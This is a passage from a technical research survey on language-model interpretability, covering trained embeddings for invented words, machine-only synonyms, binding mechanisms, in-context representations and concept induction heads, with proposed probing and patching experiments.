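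Many of the synonyms seem to come from the starting word. The embedding for using "like" started as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". None of them closed more than 5% of the gap. The embedding for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". These synonyms may reflect what remains of the starting word instead of what training added. Training the same concept from several starting words and keeping only the synonyms that recur would reduce this problem.

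The longer descriptions have a different weakness, because Gemini could have inferred the concept from Gemma's style, as Hewitt and colleagues suspect, even if Gemma had described it badly. When Gemma answered questions about the word for using "like", its replies were full of "like". A fairer test would remove the behaviour from the replies before summarising them.

A poor definition can also score well in plug-in evaluation. The training data for wrong answers consisted of factually wrong or otherwise flawed answers, but Gemma described truncated sentences and random characters. Gemini summarised this as an instruction to write random words, spelling mistakes and incomplete sentences. The instruction closed 127% of the gap because the judge rated the resulting answers as even more wrong than the training data. The description caused the behaviour the judge measured, but it left out plausible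 false statements.

A model's description of trained vectors also depends on how the question is worded. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes a soft prompt of ten vectors trained on an artificial number task. When asked about the vectors alone, the model produced incoherent fragments in several scripts. It often described the task correctly when a list of numbers followed the vectors, as in training. An uninformative self-verbalization may therefore mean only that the question was too unlike the training prompts.

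### The case of "lack"

In an informal experiment, Hewitt and colleagues prompted Gemma for ten synonyms of a new word whose embedding they had trained to elicit single-sentence answers. Gemma's output defined the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "no", "absence" and "lack" among the synonyms. The researchers then added "Give me a lack answer." to ordinary questions. One answer, a tiramisu recipe, ended "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8.

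Hewitt and colleagues tried the same sentence with Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Gemini had no trained embedding, so the effect came from the English word "lack" alone. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that seems unrelated to the concept to people but has a similar effect on models.

"Lack" closed about 65% of Gemma's gap, so it is only a rough synonym. Other nouns in the same position also shortened the answers. "Text" reduced them to 17.7 sentences and "statement" to 7.0, although "record" had no effect. Gemma had suggested all of these words, so a control with random nouns, such as "table" or "river", is still missing. "A lack answer" may also make some sense to people, since it could suggest an answer with something left out. The effect transferred to Gemini, but both models come from Google and may have learned the association from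 similar training data. Testing models from other companies would show how general the effect is.

### A word or a compressed prompt

A trained embedding can contain far more information than the name of a concept. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, an embedding has 2,048 numbers, or 32,768 bits at 16 bits per number. A token from a vocabulary of 128,256 carries at most about 17 bits, so one embedding could in theory specify about 1,900 tokens.

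*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) tested how much text a frozen model can reproduce from a single trained input vector. With Llama 3.1 8B, one vector was enough for 1,568 tokens of a book at 99% accuracy, or 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. No existing concept corresponds to a list of random words, so a single vector can produce behaviour that the model has no concept for.

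Their accuracy figure assumes that the model always sees the correct preceding text. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Progressive Cramming* that when the model had to continue from its own output, errors in the first few tokens often ruined the rest, so they required perfect reproduction. With the base version of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, one vector still held about 214 tokens on average. That is enough for a paragraph of instructions, and "Be as concise as possible" needs only a few tokens.

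The new words worked on questions outside the training data, so their embeddings didn't just store memorised answers. But "~short" could be a compressed general prompt, such as an instruction to give only the main point and leave out headings and examples. A model can follow such a prompt without treating the token as a word for brevity.

Tarasov and colleagues also found that their vectors interfered with other tasks. Putting a vector before multiple-choice questions lowered accuracy, even when the prompt also contained the text that the vector encoded. When the model had to write out its answers, performance almost collapsed. A new word could be tested for similar side effects by mentioning it without asking the model to apply it, as in "The card says ~short. What is the capital of Peru?" If later answers in the conversation become terse, the embedding acts more as a trigger for short answers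 than as a word with a meaning.

Abnormally long vectors are another warning sign. Hewitt and colleagues noticed that training could make the norm of an embedding, its length as a vector, unusually large. Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a very long starting vector may change relatively little as it passes through the network. They therefore tried adding a penalty to the loss,

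$$0.1\,\max(\lVert e\rVert - 1,\, 0),$$

where $e$ is the new embedding. The penalty improved most results but lowered the score for two new words from 76 to 54, as the table above shows. Long vectors may therefore help a word take effect next to a competing one. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, penalise only lengths above the median for the model's own vocabulary, which makes the new token easier to compare with ordinary words.

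### Style and meaning

All seven simple concepts describe how an answer looks or behaves. Learning "plest" as a word for CAT would instead require the model to say true things about plests and draw inferences from those statements.

*Concept Tokens* (Sastre and Rosá, 2026) trained embeddings on descriptions instead of sample answers. Sastre and Rosá replaced every mention of the Eiffel Tower in its Wikipedia article with a new token and trained the token's embedding to predict the text, leaving Llama 3.1 8B frozen. The model could then answer questions about the tower, summarise the main facts and solve analogies. They did the same with a 35-page article about an invented "Austral Tower" in Montevideo. The model learned that the token stood for a famous tower in Montevideo but made up names, dates and heights.

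Sastre and Rosá conclude that an embedding can select a concept the model already has but can't reliably store the facts about a new one. Their evidence is ten prompts for each tower. The article was also far longer than any text that Kuratov and colleagues fitted into one vector, so a shorter description of the Austral Tower might have worked better. Still, the difference between the towers suggests a useful test of whether a new word activates an existing concept. If it does, the model should correctly answer questions about facts that the training text left out. For the Eiffel Tower, one could remove the architect's name from the article and then use the new word to ask who designed the tower.

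A word for a style can also appear in questions that don't request the style. Africa and Holmes trained a token for traits such as reckless advice about extreme sports. They used both requests for such answers and questions that asked the model to name the behaviour in a text, say whether the token applied, or choose which of two texts showed more of the behaviour. They wanted a label that they could later use in fine-tuning and then remove, so that users couldn't bring the trait back by typing the label. A model might learn to answer questions about a word without acting on it, or the reverse, so the two abilities need separate tests.

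### A control with an arbitrary target

A suitable control would be to train a second word on a target that the model can produce but probably has no single concept for. For example, the target for "~veb" could be answers that name a metal in the second sentence, contain exactly one question and end with "marble". This control would serve the same purpose for trained embeddings as a scrambled category does for words learned from examples.

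The researcher would first check that the frozen model follows the two behaviours about equally well when the prompt describes them in English. They would then train both words with the same questions, number of examples, starting word, objective and limit on vector length. If "~veb" closed as much of its gap as "~short", a high score would show only that the vector can steer the model.

A more informative comparison would use fewer training examples and test the words in different sentences. A word that connects to an existing concept, such as "~short", should need less training data than a word for an arbitrary bundle of rules, such as "~veb". It should also work in questions unlike the training prompts, such as which of two answers is more "~short". If the model could answer these questions for "~short" but not for "~veb", then "~short" would be more than a compressed prompt, provided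 the model could make both judgments when the question states the rules in English. Otherwise, "~veb" might fail only because its rules are harder to check.

Two simpler controls, an untrained token and the starting word, would measure the effect of the added sentence itself. Africa and Holmes made such an untrained token by copying the embedding of "thing". Hewitt and colleagues found that asking for an "accurate" answer closed 27% of the gap for short answers, so part of the new word's 105% may have been there before any training.

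## Whether a new term activates the concept's existing representation

Suppose a prompt defines a plest as a small house animal that purrs, and the model correctly answers that a young plest is a kitten. At least three mechanisms could produce this answer:

1. Reactivation: after the definition, the activation at "plest" contains the direction for CAT, and the later layers process the word like "cat".
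2. A temporary link: the activation at "plest" contains little more than a pointer to the definition, and the model retrieves the definition when a question requires it.
3. A new representation: the model builds one from what the prompt says about plests, separately from the one it already has for CAT.

Correct answers don't show whether a new term activates the concept's existing representation, because attention heads can instead copy information from the definition at any later token. Using a trained embedding for the term at least rules out this copying, since the prompts contain no definition. When the prompt does define the term, researchers have to examine the activations.

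### Temporary links

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studied how a 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA forms temporary links between pieces of information in a prompt. A typical prompt stated that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. Nothing in the training data connects this Bob to Thailand, so the model has to represent in its activations which country goes with which person.

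Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model tags each pair. It adds one vector to the activation at the name and a matching one to the activation at the country:

$$h_{\text{Bob}} = f(\text{Bob}) + b_2, \qquad h_{\text{Thailand}} = g(\text{Thailand}) + b'_2$$

Alice and France have the tags $b_1$ and $b'_1$. To answer the question, the model selects the country whose tag matches Bob's.

To test this, they averaged the difference between the second country's activation and the first's over 500 samples. Because the countries varied across samples, their contributions cancelled out, leaving $b'_2 - b'_1$. Adding this difference to the activation at "France" and subtracting it from the activation at "Thailand" should swap the two tags. They did the same for the names. The table shows the model's accuracy measured against the original text.

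| Intervention | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the names' tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Same changes with random vectors | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

An accuracy near 0 means the model almost always gave each person the other's city. Swapping both sets of tags restored the right answers, as the proposal predicts.

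The tags also worked across tasks. In prompts with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with tags from other kinds of prompt. Accuracy was 0.88 with the task's own tags, 0.80 with tags from prompts about favourite foods, 0.71 with tags from prompts about coloured shapes, and 0.31 with random vectors. Guessing would give 0.33.

A model could use the same mechanism for "plest", by giving the word and its definition matching tags. But a definition may work differently, because the word and its definition mean the same thing, while Bob and Thailand do not. Feng and Steinhardt found one exception to the tag mechanism, in a task that looks more like a glossary. They listed answer options such as "A: Negative" and "C: Positive" before a film review, and tested a 13-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. They then copied in activations from a prompt with the letters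 swapped, but only those at the end of each option and the whitespace after it. This almost completely changed which letter the model associated with which option, so the option's activation must have contained the letter itself and not just a tag.

The position of a definition may matter too. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), a later study of nine models and ten tasks, reports that retrieval by position works well for items near the beginning or end of the context but becomes unreliable in the middle, where models also need other mechanisms. These experiments did not test invented words, but a researcher who puts "plest" in a long glossary should vary where its definition appears.

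Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, tested definitions given in the prompt, but for familiar words rather than new terms. One prompt defined "small" as "big" and asked for a synonym of "small". A control prompt gave the same definition to a word with few associations. In 11 model settings, the familiar word's usual meaning reduced the model's preference for the answer that fit the new definition.

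Wang then copied activations from the control prompt into the first prompt in five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Copying them at three positions (the defined word, "big" in the definition, and the word in the question) restored 92% to 106% of the lost preference. Copying them at only the best two positions restored 59% to 89%. When the activation at "big" came from a different item's definition, recovery fell for every item.

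In three of the models, Wang made these patches at layer 2 or 3, by which point little information may have moved between words. In the other two, Wang patched at layers 12 and 15, and the answer still depended on the activation inside the definition. That favours a temporary link, or at least late retrieval. However, the patching covered only antonyms, with at most 32 items per model, and an invented word has no usual meaning to overcome.

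### Known words in a new arrangement

The third mechanism requires a model to build a representation from context. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, mainly using Llama 3.1 8B. They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid, then generated a long sequence by moving from each word to a neighbouring one. The model saw only the sequence and had to continue it with a neighbour of the last word.

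At several points in the sequence, the researchers averaged each word's activations over the preceding 50 tokens. They plotted the averages along their principal components, the directions in which they varied most. As the sequence grew longer, the plot came to resemble the grid. To measure this, they used the Dirichlet energy,

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly.

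A context can add a new arrangement to words' activations without removing the one that reflects their old meanings. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a new circular order, the first two principal components of the activations still showed the calendar order, and the new order appeared in the third and fourth. The model's predictions nevertheless switched from the calendar order to the new one as the model was given more examples.

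*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation of the model's success. An induction circuit applies the rule that if B followed A earlier, B is likely to follow A again. That rule always produces a valid neighbour in these sequences, so the model doesn't need a map of the grid to apply it. The reply also reports that disabling the attention heads in these circuits substantially reduced performance.

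The map could even be a by-product of such a circuit. If each word's activation includes some information about the previous word, averaging a word's activations over many visits mixes in information about its neighbours, which makes neighbours look alike. Park and colleagues compared the model's accuracy with a rule that copies perfectly after seeing a word once or twice, and neither version matched. But this doesn't rule out a circuit whose influence grows gradually with repetition.

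They also changed the first few principal components of the current word's activation to match the average for another word, then checked whether the most probable continuation was a neighbour of that other word.

| Intervention | Words in a ring | Words in a grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% |
| Two components | 61% | 57% |
| Three components | 77% | 68% |

The components affect the output, but they also help distinguish one word from another. The intervention may have made "apple" look like "bird", and an induction circuit would then supply the words that had followed "bird". The intervention therefore doesn't show that the model used the map.

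*Context Is King* (2026) raises a similar difficulty. It uses prompts that put known items in a new order, then replaces one item's activation with another's. When the model reasoned step by step, this patch changed its answer to the item after the substituted one in the new order every time, and to the item after it in the usual order at most 14% of the time. But the prompt still contained the new order, so the patch may have supplied only the item's identity. Patching the activation into a prompt without that order would be more informative.

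*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models learn the arrangement in the same kind of task but often can't use it flexibly. Finding a new structure around "plest" therefore wouldn't show that the model can reason with that structure.

### Attention heads that copy meanings

Induction circuits usually copy single tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a second kind of attention head that copies whole words by their meaning. They studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo-2 7B and Pythia 6.9B.

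To find these heads, the researchers used words made of several tokens, such as "waxwing" ("w", "ax", "wing"). Each prompt contained random tokens followed by such a word, then the same random tokens again. They copied one head's output into a prompt whose first half they had replaced, and measured how much the probability of "ax" rose. Since "w" comes first, a head that raises the probability of "ax" probably carries the whole word, and they called such heads concept induction heads. To find token induction heads, they measured the effect on the next token in a random string.

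Feucht and colleagues then disabled the highest-ranked heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with averages from ordinary text. In Llama 2, disabling the concept heads reduced accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but left the copying of nonsense tokens intact. Disabling the token heads had the opposite effect. The model could still copy English words in either case. With 32 token heads disabled, it paraphrased a passage that it would otherwise have copied word for word. The separation was less clear in Pythia, where disabling token heads also damaged translation.

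The concept heads also worked across languages. Feucht and colleagues copied the outputs of 80 of Llama 2's 1,024 heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. When the first prompt asked for the Italian word for "child", the model tended to answer the second with the Chinese word for "child". The researchers had ranked the heads without using translations, which makes this result more convincing. Copying the outputs of a different group of heads, which carry information about the task, changed the output language but not the concept.

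These experiments used words the model already knew, but they suggest a test for "plest". A model can repeat an undefined "plest" only by copying its tokens, much as it would repeat a nonsense string. If a definition connects the word to CAT, a model with its token heads disabled might write "cat" when asked to repeat "plest". It should write "cat" less often without the definition, and should write "dog" if the definition describes a dog. This test is a proposal, and a success would not show whether the remaining heads copied CAT from "plest" or from the definition.

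### A direct test

A more direct test would combine a probe with activation patching. No published study appears to have run this test either. Wang's experiment comes closest, but it used familiar words and kept the definition in the prompt.

The researcher would first train a probe to distinguish "cat" from other nouns in the same sentences. The other nouns should include hard negatives such as "dog" and "fox", or the probe may learn to detect any animal. *Before the Word* (2026) describes suitable materials: 200 concrete nouns, each with a description, a paraphrase and a closely related noun as a hard negative. Language models wrote these materials, so people should check them before use.

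The next step is to apply the probe to the last token of "plest" in a neutral sentence, such as "I saw a plest yesterday". The model processes text from left to right, so a definition can't affect an earlier occurrence of the word. The comparison therefore needs the same sentence in several prompts:

- with no definition;
- after a definition that describes a cat without using the word "cat";
- after a wrong definition of similar length, which describes a dog;
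- with "cat" in place of "plest".

The researcher can then calculate the share of the gap closed, as for trained embeddings. The baseline is the average probe score without a definition, and the target is the average score for "cat". Suppose the scores are −2 without a definition, 4 with the right one and 6 for "cat". The right definition closes 75% of the gap. If the dog definition gives a score of 1, it closes 37.5%, so half the apparent effect comes from describing any pet. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) uses a similar percentage to measure how far a patch restores a word's usual representation. It compares whole activations near the end of the network, which would be a useful second measure here.

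Mentioning purring elsewhere in the prompt could also raise the CAT score at every later word. To control for this, a researcher could define "plest" as a cat and a second invented word as a dog, then swap the definitions. The CAT score should be higher at whichever word is defined as a cat.

Finally, the researcher would copy the activation at "plest" into a prompt that asks for a translation from English into French, at the last token of the word to translate, as Dumas and colleagues did with ordinary words. The new prompt must not contain the definition. A second version could ask for a definition instead of a translation. The three mechanisms predict different results:

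| Mechanism | CAT probe at "plest" | Translation after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Reactivation | close to the score for "cat" | "chat" |
| Temporary link | close to the score without a definition | no more often "chat" than without a definition |
| New representation | low or intermediate | uncertain, perhaps a related word such as "animal" |

If the dog definition reactivates the existing concept, the model should answer "chien". Without a definition, a patch from "plest" should not raise the probability of either answer more than a patch from another undefined word does. A patch from "cat" shows how well the method works when the concept is certainly present. If that patch fails, a failure with "plest" is uninformative.

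A positive result could also occur if the activation contains a description, such as "small house animal that purrs", from which later layers derive "chat". To test whether the model uses CAT itself, the researcher could subtract the CAT direction at "plest" and ask what a young plest is called. If "kitten" becomes much less probable, and subtracting the DOG direction instead has little effect, the model probably relies on the existing concept.

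A negative result can also mislead. The definition of "plest" is little help in predicting what follows "I saw a plest yesterday", so the model may not retrieve it. CAT may appear only when a question requires it, and then at the end of the question instead of at "plest". The researcher should therefore also test the end of the question, using a probe trained at the same position in questions about cats. CAT might also appear at a later layer for "plest" than for "cat", so the patch should cover several layers.

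### A term taught in one language and used in another

A literature search found no experiment that introduces a new term in one language, either in the prompt or by training, and tests it in another. The simplest version would define "plest" in English as a word for cat and ask in French what a young plest is called, with "chaton" as the right answer. Transfer could be measured as Lim and colleagues do, by dividing the number of questions a model answers correctly in both languages by the number it answers correctly in the first. If a model answers 80 questions about new terms correctly in English, and 60 of those in French, the transfer is 75%. Asking the same questions without the definitions would show how much of this comes from guessing.

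However, success would be weak evidence of a shared concept, because the model could translate the English definition and answer from that. Copying the activation at "plest" into a French prompt without the definition would prevent this.

A researcher could also remove the definition by training an embedding for "plest" on English text alone, using the method of Hewitt and colleagues, and then using the token in French questions about facts that the training text left out. A second embedding, trained on a French translation of the same text, would show how well the model can do without transfer. If the English embedding did almost as well in French as the French one, the new term would probably have connected to something that both languages use. If it did much worse, the researcher should test it on the same questions in English before blaming the change of language, since the embedding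 may not have captured the concept.
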